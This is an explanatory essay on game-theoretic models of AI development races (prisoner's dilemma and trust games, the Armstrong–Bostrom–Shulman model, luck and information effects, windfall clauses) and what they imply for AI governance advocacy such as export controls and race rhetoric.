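# Game-theoretic models of AI races and the value of governance advocacy

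## What a race model is and why advocates need one

A race model is a mathematical description of rivals who want to build the same technology first and who can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the AI literature, the rivals are companies or states, and the prize is a system powerful enough to give its owner a large economic or military advantage. A carelessly built system may also cause a disaster that harms every player, including the winner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) started this literature and introduced much of its vocabulary.

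Race models have recently become relevant to public debate. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing, or holding AI development to a speed that safety work can keep up with. Several rival executives backed him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on the tools that pacing would need. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount these events in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* and identify the obstacle: each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

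Governance advocates, people who organise to change laws, agreements or official policy on AI, can encourage both caution and racing with the same action. Suppose a group wants Washington to stop the sale of advanced AI chips to China. If it succeeds, Chinese developers will have less computing power, and American developers may feel free to spend longer on testing. But Beijing may see the ban as an attempt to hold China back permanently, and respond by spending more on its own programme and taking less care. Or suppose the group gets meetings with officials by telling them that whoever leads in AI will dominate the century. Officials who believe this will take AI seriously, but some will also conclude that safety rules would put their country behind. Companies already use that argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that OpenAI has opposed particular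 regulations, such as rules on copyrighted material, by saying that they would hurt the United States in its race with China.

A campaign affects the risk of disaster through the safety measure it may win and through its influence on how hard rivals race. The change in risk that comes through rivals' behaviour is the race effect, and it can be harmful or helpful. A licensing law that cut the chance of disaster by two percentage points would come with an overall increase in risk if the arguments used to pass it raised that chance by three. The value of a campaign therefore depends partly on the race effect, but nobody can observe this effect directly, because that would require comparing the race that happens with the one that would have happened without the campaign. A model at least lets an advocate reason about whether the effect is likely to be harmful or helpful.

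### A small game

In economics, a game is any situation in which each player's outcome depends on the choices of all the players. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which every choice is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium is stable only in this sense, and players can be stuck in one that all of them dislike.

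*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, presents a race model simple enough to solve by hand. Two countries each choose either a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one of them will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance, and that country receives the larger prize. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building AGI. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops below half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by an amount that represents the added risk of catastrophe.

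The RAND authors leave the quantities as symbols, so any figures will do for illustration. Let the first country's prize be 10 and the other's 2, and let a careful country facing a racing one have a 25 percent chance of coming first. Two careful countries then expect 6 each, halfway between 10 and 2. A country that races alone expects 8 before the shared cost, and the careful country it leaves behind expects 4. Set the shared cost at 1 and the payoffs are these, with Country 1's number first in each cell:

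| Shared cost of 1 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Country 1 does better by racing whether Country 2 holds back (7 against 6) or races (5 against 3). Country 2 faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 5, although each would get 6 if neither raced. A game like this, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off, is called a prisoner's dilemma.

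Now raise the shared cost to 3 and change nothing else.

| Shared cost of 3 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1 races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Racing is still the best response to a racer (3 against 1), but the best response to a country that holds back is now to hold back as well (6 against 5). The game has two equilibria, one where both countries race and one where neither does, and both countries prefer the second. This is a trust game, also called a stag hunt, trust dilemma or coordination game, in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would. With these figures, the best response to a country that holds back switches from racing to holding back at a shared cost of 2. That is how much racing against such a country adds to the racer's expected prize, ignoring the danger.

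In the second table, Country 1 should hold back only if it thinks Country 2 is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. A shared cost of 10 would lower that threshold to one in five. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust game and chooses payoffs under which joint restraint is worth ten times as much as a joint race. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least about a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This matters to advocates because a message can restart a race without changing any payoff, by making one government doubt that the other will hold back.

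Whether a race is a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma matters for policy. In a trust game, neither side wants to cheat on a partner who is keeping the bargain, so inspection that reveals cheating can be most of what an agreement needs, as Katzke and Futerman argue. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would cheat even if the other kept the bargain, so an agreement needs penalties or some other change in the payoffs.

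Writers disagree about which game the real AI race resembles. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma because states care more about relative capability than about absolute safety. Defeat by a rival looks immediate, while loss of control over one's own AI lies in the future. The forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that if an AI catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a ten percent chance of catastrophe is enough to turn the dilemma into a trust game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the standard dilemma and revise its payoffs. When they lower the payoff of a joint race, racing remains the dominant choice. It loses its clear advantage only when they also lower the payoff of racing alone, which they do because they doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. Even then, racing alone and joint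 restraint have equal payoffs in their table, so a player still loses nothing by racing. Warnings about how bad a race would be for everyone are therefore weaker than they sound, because the deciding payoff is what a country expects to get by racing while its rival does not.

More outcomes are possible than these two. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that when catastrophe is costly enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. Under other conditions, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. Fudenberg and Koh, who let two firms adjust their speed continuously, find that only racing occurs when the danger is low and only pacing when it is high, while either can occur in between. None of these writers has measured the payoffs. They disagree mainly about what the payoffs are, and a government acts on its own beliefs about them.

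### The terms of the trade

In larger models, players no longer choose simply between racing and holding back. Each chooses a safety level from 0 (no precaution) to 1 (complete precaution). Safety slows a player down, since capability tests and staged releases take time and staff that could have gone into the next system. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the winner's safety level is also the chance that its system causes no disaster. The other players' safety levels don't affect this risk, but a disaster leaves every player with nothing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same set-up to firms, where each firm that lowers its safety to improve its chance of winning gives its competitors a reason to do the same. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only the unsafe player bears the risk, and it may lose what it has gained so far. Conclusions from that model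 don't automatically apply to a catastrophe that affects everyone.

A player's capability is its ability to build the system without cutting safety, and it includes computing power, talent and research progress. The spread of capability across players is µ. When µ is large, capability decides most races and cutting safety helps little. When µ is close to zero, the players are nearly equal and a small cut in safety can decide who wins. The lead, Δ, is the gap between the leader and the laggard.

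Enmity, e, measures how bad a rival's safe victory is for a player, from 0, where the player does not mind who wins, to 1, where the rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out players who would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, and players for whom a disaster is far worse than any defeat. Roussel and colleagues object to the second omission, so they let the harm from a loss of control exceed the whole value of winning. Most of the scope for a moratorium in their model depends on this choice.

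Decisiveness, m, is how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. When decisiveness is extreme, the better performer always wins, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. It is moderate in the worked example above, where the careful country still wins a quarter of the time. Roussel and colleagues model a similar effect through technological uncertainty. When nobody is sure that the goal is within reach, sprinting is less worthwhile and pausing is rational in more cases.

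The information condition describes who knows what about capability. Capability can be unknown to everyone, including the player itself, private (each player knows only its own) or public. Armstrong and colleagues thought the first case was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew what money and knowledge they had but not how hard the problem was. Strategists disagree about whether more information is good. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, Sarah Kreps sees the danger in the long period when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, while Miles Brundage sees it in speed itself.

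### Two policies and what they might move

Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to a rival state. The United States has applied them to China's AI industry since 2022. Their most obvious target is the lead, since a rival with fewer chips should fall further behind. They might also reduce the number of racers, if some developers can no longer compete, or change the information condition, if the rival turns to smuggled or domestically made chips and its capability becomes harder to judge. And they might raise enmity, because the rival has new reasons to fear the victory of a state that is trying to hold it back. These changes can push disaster risk in different directions. Even a longer lead could raise or lower the risk, because the leader may feel safe enough to slow down while the laggard cuts corners to catch up.

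Strategic-stakes rhetoric is public argument that whoever leads in AI will gain decisive national power. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival would be at stake. Such rhetoric changes beliefs, chiefly about enmity or the size of the gap between winning and losing. In the worked example with a shared cost of 3, suppose both governments come to think first place is worth 18 instead of 10. Racing alone then adds 4 to the expected prize, which is more than the shared cost, so the trust game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma even though neither side's chips or laboratories have changed. The rhetoric might also add a racer by persuading a state that had been content to watch. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who thought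 in 2025 that no true race to AGI had begun, feared that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy in this way. The rhetoric can also damage safety measures. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

### What the evidence can show

Theory gives the direction of an effect under stated assumptions. The RAND game shows that a larger first-mover prize makes restraint harder to sustain, provided that acceleration raises both the chance of winning and the danger, that the two countries are alike, and that both see the same payoffs. The paper lists these conditions as limits and notes that relaxing them could change the game. The sizes of effects in such models come from the assumed numbers. Roussel and colleagues, for instance, give racing a 15 percent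 chance of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers that they acknowledge carry serious uncertainty. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's tables, only the order of the payoffs is meaningful.

Experiments put people into small games with known payoffs and record what they do. They can show whether players cut safety when a model predicts they will, and whether changing a single condition changes behaviour. But volunteers playing for modest sums are in a very different position from a cabinet deciding on a national programme. Wargames, in which experts or officials act out a crisis, are closer to the real setting but much less controlled, because nobody fixes the payoffs and each game runs only a few times.

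Observation means studying what states and firms have done, in earlier technology races and in this one. The players and stakes are real, but many things change at once. If a government spends more on AI after a rival cuts off its chips, the ban may have caused the increase, or the government may have already planned it.

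## The first model: one race, one winner

Armstrong and colleagues published their model in 2013 as a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and in 2016 as a journal article. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, with every value from 0 to µ equally likely. The team then chooses its safety level, s, and its score is c − s. The team with the highest score always wins, and its s is the chance that its system causes no disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams.

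Full safety lowers a team's score by one unit, so µ shows how large the range of capability is relative to that reduction. When µ is 2, a team at the top of the range can take every precaution and still beat a reckless team whose capability is below 1. When µ is 0.1, a team can make up for any shortfall in capability by giving up a tenth of full safety.

### Solving the race

The solution depends on what the teams know. When capabilities are unknown or private, solving the model means finding the safety level at which a team would gain exactly as much as it would lose by cutting safety by a tiny amount, ε.

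Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Every team then faces the same choice, so in equilibrium they all pick the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety by ε, this changes a loss into a win only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε. Capabilities are spread evenly over a range of width µ, so the chance of this is ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × es/µ. But the cut also adds a disaster risk of ε to the races that the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en). If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

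Under private information, a team with capability x can fit its safety to x, and the solution is a rule, s(x). Armstrong and colleagues assume that more capable teams still end up with higher scores, so a team wins if all its n − 1 rivals have lower capability. The probability of that is (x/µ)^(n−1), and a cut of ε costs the team ε times this amount. The gain depends on how tightly scores bunch together. If safety rises with capability at a rate s′(x), scores rise at a rate of only 1 − s′(x), so the cut takes the team past rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) higher than its own. The chance that the best rival lies in that band is (n − 1)x^(n−2)/µ^(n−1) times its width, and overtaking is again worth es. When gain equals cost, most of the terms cancel and leave

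e(n − 1) × s(x) = x × (1 − s′(x)).

The straight line s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, solves this equation, so the weakest teams take the most risk.

Under public information, let Δ be the gap in capability between the best team and the runner-up, and let s be the leader's safety. To overtake, the runner-up must set its own safety below s − Δ, so its expected payoff is also below s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller. For example, if enmity is 0.5 and the gap is 0.2, the leader sets its safety at 0.4. The runner-up would have to set its safety below 0.2 to win, for an expected payoff below 0.2, while losing gives it 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

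The 2013 report does not give the runner-up's safety level, but *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) does for two states. That level is (1 − e) times the leader's. In the example it is 0.2, which makes the runner-up's score equal to the leader's. The leader would therefore lose the race if it took any more precautions. When enmity is 1, the runner-up takes no precautions, but this does no damage in the model because the runner-up never wins.

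The disaster risk is the average of 1 − s over all possible races. Under private information, the average runs over the capability of the best of n teams. Under public information, it runs over the gap between the best two, which has a mean of µ/(n + 1).

| Information condition | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Private | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)^n/[(n + 1)µ^n] |
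| Public | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise add (µ − e)^(n+1)/[e(n + 1)µ^n] to this |

### What the formulas show

With two teams, the formulas give the disaster risks below. The values of µ and e are illustrative, since nobody has measured either for AI.

| µ | e | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
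| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Some results hold for every value of µ, e and n. Higher enmity never lowers the risk, and a wider spread of capability never raises it. The risk when teams know no one's capability, including their own, is never higher than under the other two conditions. If the model is roughly right, an advocate can therefore be fairly confident about the direction of the effect of a change in enmity, but its size depends on µ. When capabilities are unknown, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 adds 50 percentage points of risk if µ is 1 and nothing if µ is 2.

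The paper became well known for the claim in its abstract that danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. Later papers often repeat this without conditions. Roussel and colleagues, for instance, credit the model with showing that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely. In the second row of the table, however, public information lowers the risk from 0.56 to 0.42, and the body of the 2013 report states that public information can be safer than private when µ and e are both low. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, which builds on the model, more carefully says that more information often raises the danger.

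The exception covers many cases. With two teams, the formulas imply that public information is safer when µ is below about 1.67 at an enmity of 0.5, and below about 2.17 at an enmity of 0.25. The exception disappears only at maximum enmity, where the two conditions are equally risky up to µ = 1 and public information is worse beyond that. So neither opponents nor supporters of compulsory disclosure of AI capabilities can cite the model without first saying how hostile the developers are and how much capability matters.

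The risk differs between the two conditions because the danger comes from close races when capabilities are public and from weak winners when they are private. A winner can be weak only if every team is weak, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µ^n as µ grows, where n is the number of teams. The chance that the best two teams are close shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ. With five teams, µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 22 percent under public information and about 1 percent under private information.

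At low enmity, public information is safer than private information, for a reason the 2013 report does not discuss. As e approaches zero, the leader's safety under public information, Δ/e, reaches 1 for almost any gap. Under private information, safety approaches s(x) = x, so weak teams still take large risks even though they barely mind losing. A very weak team almost never wins, so it loses almost nothing by giving up safety. Slightly stronger teams must then cut their own safety to stay ahead of it, and the cuts spread up the whole range of capability. With two teams and µ at 1, the private risk never falls below one third, however low enmity gets. This is hard to believe of near-allies, which is a reason to treat the private column as a product of strict assumptions.

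Adding teams usually raises the risk. Under unknown and public information, an extra team never lowers it. Armstrong and colleagues point out that under private information it can, because a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19 to 44 percent. With a µ of 5, the same change lowers it from 3 percent to about 1. The effect reverses at a µ of about 3.8, where the risk is about 5 percent, so in this example the extra teams reduce the risk only when it is already fairly low. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams is the most useful way to change their number, and that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

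UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a newer model from the University of Chicago in which more competitors also make the race to AGI riskier. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and the more firms share it, the more of it goes into speed. This mechanism doesn't depend on the 2013 formulas, so the result about the number of competitors is sturdier than the one about information.

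The 2016 article is more cautious than the report. Armstrong and colleagues added a sentence to its abstract saying that the lessons for safe development depend on whether the results hold in more realistic models.

### The assumptions, one at a time

**Certain victory.** Emery-Xu and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the highest score always wins, because it implies that teams understand the research process perfectly. If the weaker team can win by luck, public information can become the safer condition even when enmity is high. The score formula also assumes that every precaution slows a team by the same amount and that everyone knows how much safety it adds. If the first precautions slowed teams only a little, teams would probably take more of them.

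The model assumes that all teams have the same enmity, meaning that they mind losing equally. Suppose instead that two teams have different enmities and know each other's capabilities. The leader's safety is still Δ/e, but e is now the runner-up's enmity, because the leader needs just enough speed to make a challenge unattractive. With a capability gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.8 if the runner-up's enmity is 0.25 and 0.2 if it is 1. If this carries over to real races, a message that makes the runner-up more afraid of losing does more harm than one that alarms the leader. The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that a state which takes disaster seriously still lowers its safety when it faces a rival that doesn't.

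**A single prize.** The race ends when one team finishes. The loser gets no prize of its own and never switches its system on. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption but concede that a losing state might still build its own system. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count as well. In the first row of the table, where capabilities are unknown, their formula halves each team's safety if the two teams contribute equally to the overall risk, and the chance of disaster rises from 0.50 to 0.75. Safety falls because each team bears the full burden of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit. Real developers also sell products while they compete, whereas a team in the model earns nothing until the race ends.

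Capping enmity at 1 excludes a team that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Contrary to the objection of Roussel and colleagues, it still allows for a catastrophe that does more harm than victory does good. The values of 1 for victory and 0 for catastrophe only mark the ends of a scale, and a team's choices depend on where defeat lies between them. For example, if victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a catastrophe −9, defeat lies nine tenths of the way up from catastrophe to victory, which is an enmity of 0.1.

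In general, the payoffs of Roussel and colleagues translate into e = W/(1 + C), where W is the winner's advantage and C the cost of catastrophe. So the 2013 model already covers a catastrophe far worse than defeat, as a case of low enmity. Roussel and colleagues' new outcomes must come from their other changes, which are luck and a plain choice between pausing and racing. If a government came to fear disaster more, its enmity in the 2013 model would fall, even though its feelings about its rival had not changed. With two teams, µ at 1 and enmity at 0.1, the risk of disaster is zero under unknown information, 10 percent under public information and 39 percent under private information.

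The model leaves out time. Each team chooses its safety once, so a developer that discovers halfway through that its system is dangerous can't slow down. Chance fixes each team's capability, which then stays the same whatever anyone spends or loses. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others. But teams that can watch each other closely enough to do that could also answer restraint with restraint, which a single choice rules out. Models that include time give more varied results. Fudenberg and Koh find that tied firms both pause while their capabilities are not too far ahead of safety and race once they are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard holds back a risky technology unless it catches up.

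### Sharing the winner's gains

Since lower enmity never raises the risk, a policy that makes losing less painful should help. Armstrong and colleagues mention building trust, sharing technology and merging into joint projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* works out one such policy in detail. Under a windfall clause, firms promise in advance that if they make extremely large profits from AI, they will donate a share τ to good causes. The model adds donation enmity, which measures how a firm feels about money going to those causes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

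A pledge reduces what the winner keeps, but it also narrows the gap between winning and losing, because the same donations are made whichever firm wins. If firms pledge a share τ of the windfall and d is donation enmity, the pledge multiplies the enmity between firms by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). Firms then behave exactly as they would in the original race with this lower enmity. In the paper's standard case, two firms have public capabilities, µ is 2 and enmity is 0.5. If they pledge half the windfall and donation enmity is 0.2, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28 and the disaster risk falls from 23 percent to 13 percent. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.58 to 0.67, because the lower disaster risk is worth more to it than the money it gives up.

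If firms pledge the whole windfall, none of them gains by winning and all of them take full precautions. In the standard case, they are still better off than with no clause if donation enmity is below about 0.4. Firms accept worse terms as the race gets more dangerous. In the first row of the table, under public information, each firm has only a one-in-six chance of winning safely and gets nothing if a rival does. It would pledge the whole windfall even to causes it considered about four fifths as bad as a disaster. The paper warns policymakers not to make the race more dangerous to collect signatures, because the talks might fail and leave everyone worse off.

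Firms could also sign once they know who is ahead. In the earlier example, where the gap is 0.2 and the leader's safety is 0.4, a pledge of about 65 percent brings the leader to full safety if donation enmity is 0.2. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.87 and the runner-up's from 0.20 to 0.70. According to the paper, this makes early pledges credible, because a firm that learns its position would usually still prefer the clause to no clause. However, the leader might want to negotiate a smaller pledge.

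These gains depend on public information and certain victory, which make safety respond sharply to enmity. The paper reports broadly the same results under private information, but there a pledge of even slightly less than the whole windfall does much less than under public information. With two firms and µ at 2, the private formula gives a risk of at least 8 percent however small enmity becomes, compared with 19 percent without a clause. The firms can settle on full safety only if they pledge the whole windfall, which removes every reason to win.

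Nothing in the model makes the winner pay. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can benefit while staying out. But once a firm has won safely, it does best by keeping everything, and the paper acknowledges that it may by then be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. The paper argues that firms will look for credible ways to bind themselves because they have so much to gain from a working clause. Those gains are a good reason to sign, but they don't give the winner a reason to keep its promise. States would find it even harder to bind one another, and the paper leaves cross-border clauses involving competitors other than firms to future research.

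## When luck matters: information about rivals

Emery-Xu and colleagues, writing in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, keep the first model's payoffs, safety levels and even spread of capability, but they let luck help to decide the winner. Their game has two states, and each one's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety. The chance that state i beats state j is

exp(m·k_i) / (exp(m·k_i) + exp(m·k_j)),

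where m is decisiveness. Only the difference in performance matters. When m is 0, every race is a coin toss. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 5 and 98 percent if m is 20.

Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which line of research will work, because money and talent then give only a weak advantage. It is higher when the route is clear and the better-resourced side can follow it. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager 2022), an early draft of the same work, applies this to AI, treating the race as decisive if developers can reach transformative AI by adding computing power to known algorithms, and much less decisive if they must first find a new algorithm.

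### How much safety each state gives up

Start with public information. Suppose a state that wins with probability P cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε × mP(1 − P), and turning a defeat into a victory is worth s_i − (1 − e)s_j. The cut also adds a disaster risk of ε to the races it would have won anyway, which costs ε × P. Gain and loss are equal when

m(1 − P)(s_i − (1 − e)s_j) = 1.

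Each state has an equation like this, and together the equations have one solution. If the two capabilities are equal, each state's safety is 2/(me), or 1 if that is smaller. If they are unequal, solving the equations takes a computer or a long calculation by hand. The table gives the solution for a capability lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, which are illustrative values.

| Decisiveness (m) | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Disaster risk |
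|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 55% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 60% | 15% |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% | 64% |
| Unbounded | 0.40 | 0.20 | 100% | 60% |

The laggard gives up more safety than the leader, which closes part of the gap. At m = 5, a lead of 0.2 in capability gives the leader a 60 percent chance of winning, rather than 73 percent. The bottom row shows the first model, with the safety levels from the earlier example. Its risk is slightly lower than at m = 20 because the careless laggard no longer wins any races. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar pattern in their simulations, where risk under public information rises steeply with decisiveness and then falls slightly once m passes 20. They prove that when capabilities are unknown or private, more decisiveness always means more risk, unless the risk is zero.

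The other two conditions need one more quantity. Let F(x) be the chance that a state with capability x beats a randomly drawn rival that takes the same precautions. When capabilities are unknown, each state sets its safety at

µ / (2e × [F(µ) − F(0)]), or 1 if that is smaller.

The bracket is the difference between the strongest possible state's chance of winning and the weakest's. More luck makes this difference smaller, so a state expects to gain less by cutting corners. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, safety is 0.95 when m is 6 and falls toward 0.8 as m grows without bound. When m is below about 4.8, both states take every precaution.

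Under private information, a state with capability x sets its safety at

[∫ F(c)^e dc] / F(x)^e, with c running from −∞ to x,

again capped at 1. Stronger states are more careful, as before. As m grows without bound, F(c) becomes c/µ and the expression shrinks to x/(1 + e), which is the first model's rule for two teams. The bracket in the formula for unknown capabilities becomes 1, which leaves µ/(2e). So the first model is the limiting case in all three conditions.

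### Two opposite effects of disclosure

In the limiting case with enmity at 0.5, a state with a capability of 1 leads a rival with 0.4. If each knows only its own capability, the leader sets its safety at 1/1.5, or 0.67, and the disaster risk is 33 percent. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that its lead is large enough for it to take every precaution, and the risk drops to zero. If the rival's capability is 0.9 instead, the leader still chooses 0.67 when capabilities are private, because it can't see how close the rival is. Making them public cuts the leader's safety to 0.2 and raises the risk to 80 percent.

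Disclosure therefore makes rivals more cautious if they turn out to be far apart and less cautious if they turn out to be close. Luck considerably reduces the second effect. In the first model, two states known to be exactly equal take no precautions, but when luck matters, they keep their safety at 0.8 for m = 5 and an enmity of 0.5.

Whether disclosure is good on average depends on how often the race is close and on how much safety close rivals give up. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot the risk for µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, and find that private information is riskier when m is below about 6, while public information is riskier above that. They explain that when winning becomes more a matter of luck, states raise their safety quickly if they can see each other and slowly if they can't. This leads to the paper's best-known conclusion, that public information is safer except in highly decisive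 races.

This conclusion needs some checking, beginning with the condition that the paper prints for the limiting case. Public information is supposed to be riskier than private information when µ > ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e). The journal version has the cube, and so do the August 2023 working paper and the 2022 draft. But the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a square. For two teams and a µ of at least 1 + e, the private risk is (1 + e)²/(3µ²) and the public risk is (3eµ − e²)/(3µ²), so public information is riskier when

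µ > ((e + 1)² + e²)/(3e).

With µ at 2 and enmity at 0.5, the risk in the first model was 19 percent under private information and 23 percent under public information. Using the square gives a threshold of 1.67, which fits these results. Using the cube gives 2.42, which would make public information safer at these values.

Even the corrected condition works only up to an enmity of about 0.62, because beyond that the threshold falls below 1 + e. For more hostile rivals, the first model's formulas give µ > e/(1 − ((1 − e)/(1 + e))^(1/3)). At an enmity of 0.9, this threshold is 1.44, which matches the paper's figure. The risk under both conditions therefore approaches 49.5 percent as m grows, so the gap that opens above m = 6 must close again.

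The private-information formula has a more serious problem. When µ is almost zero, all states have practically the same capability and know it, so there is nothing to disclose and the information condition can't matter. Yet with enmity at 1, the formulas for unknown and public capabilities give a safety of 2/m, while the private one gives about 1.39/m. At m = 4, these are 0.5 and 0.35.

The likely reason is that F measures how much luck obscures differences in capability, whereas in the game luck affects performance. Strong states use part of their advantage to be safer, so performance varies less than capability and luck matters more than F implies. The formula therefore exaggerates the risk under private information.

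The error is large enough to change the comparison. At m = 6, with the figure's values, the published formula gives a private risk of about 43 percent, close to the public risk of about 44 percent, so the curves meet there. A direct numerical solution of the private race, with five evenly spaced levels of capability, gives about 35 percent. At m = 4 it gives about 23 percent, compared with 31 percent under public information. By these rough figures, public information is riskier on both sides of the reported crossover. The claim that luck tips the balance towards openness needs a new calculation before anyone relies on it. The first model's result, that openness is safer on average when enmity and µ are both low, still stands.

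In the first model, weak teams with private information took large risks even when they barely minded losing. Adding luck removes this oddity, because a weak team then has some chance of winning and would waste it by winning carelessly. Full precautions by every team are an equilibrium if enmity is below about 1.39/m (0.23 at m = 6), even though the teams can't see each other's work.

### Shared responsibility, unequal enmity and regime type

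Emery-Xu and colleagues define overall safety as γ times the winner's safety plus (1 − γ) times the loser's, with γ between 0.5 and 1, so that the loser's precautions count as well. The right value of γ for AI depends on how the technology develops. If one discovery suddenly gives a single developer a powerful system, γ is close to 1. If capabilities grow gradually, the loser's system is nearly as powerful as the winner's, and γ is closer to 0.5.

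When capabilities are unknown, sharing responsibility multiplies each state's safety by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), before the cap at 1. With equal weights, this factor is 0.75 at an enmity of 0.5 and 0.55 at an enmity of 0.9. Under private information, the risk also rises because the loser tends to be the weaker and less careful state, and its carelessness now matters too. In the public-information simulations, at m = 5 and m = 10, risk likewise rises as the loser's safety matters more. So the first model probably understates the danger of a race in which everyone who competes also deploys.

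Enmity can be high because the states are already rivals, or because the technology would give its owner so much power that losing to anyone would hurt. A new fighter jet involves little enmity in this sense, even between bitter rivals, because coming second does little harm. As in the first model, higher enmity never raises safety. It does the most damage when combined with high decisiveness and shared responsibility, and the risk can then get close to its maximum even if enmity is fairly low.

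The paper varies enmity but keeps it the same for both states, though the equations above also work with unequal values. When two equally capable states race at m = 10 and both have an enmity of 0.25, each sets its safety at 0.8 and the risk is 20 percent. If one state's enmity rises to 1, its safety falls to 0.31, and its rival, seeing this, lowers its own to 0.38. The risk is then 67 percent. Raising the second state's enmity to 1 as well increases the risk only to 80 percent. Alarming just one government, whichever it is, causes most of the increase.

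The last extension lets states differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. The more states mind disaster on average, the safer the race is in every information condition. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret these views as a difference between democracies and autocracies, by analogy with evidence that democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. That link is an assumption, and the mathematical result doesn't depend on it.

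### Transparency, evaluations and warnings

A disclosure law and a warning about a rival's progress both give competitors information, but their effects are assessed differently. A law takes effect before anyone knows how close future races will be, so its effect is an average over all of them. The effect of a warning depends on the gap between the rivals at the time.

For a disclosure law, the level of enmity matters most, because in the limiting case the range of µ over which public information is safer shrinks as enmity rises. This suggests that compulsory reporting among companies in one country, or among allies, is more promising than a scheme that shows the United States and China exactly how far apart they are.

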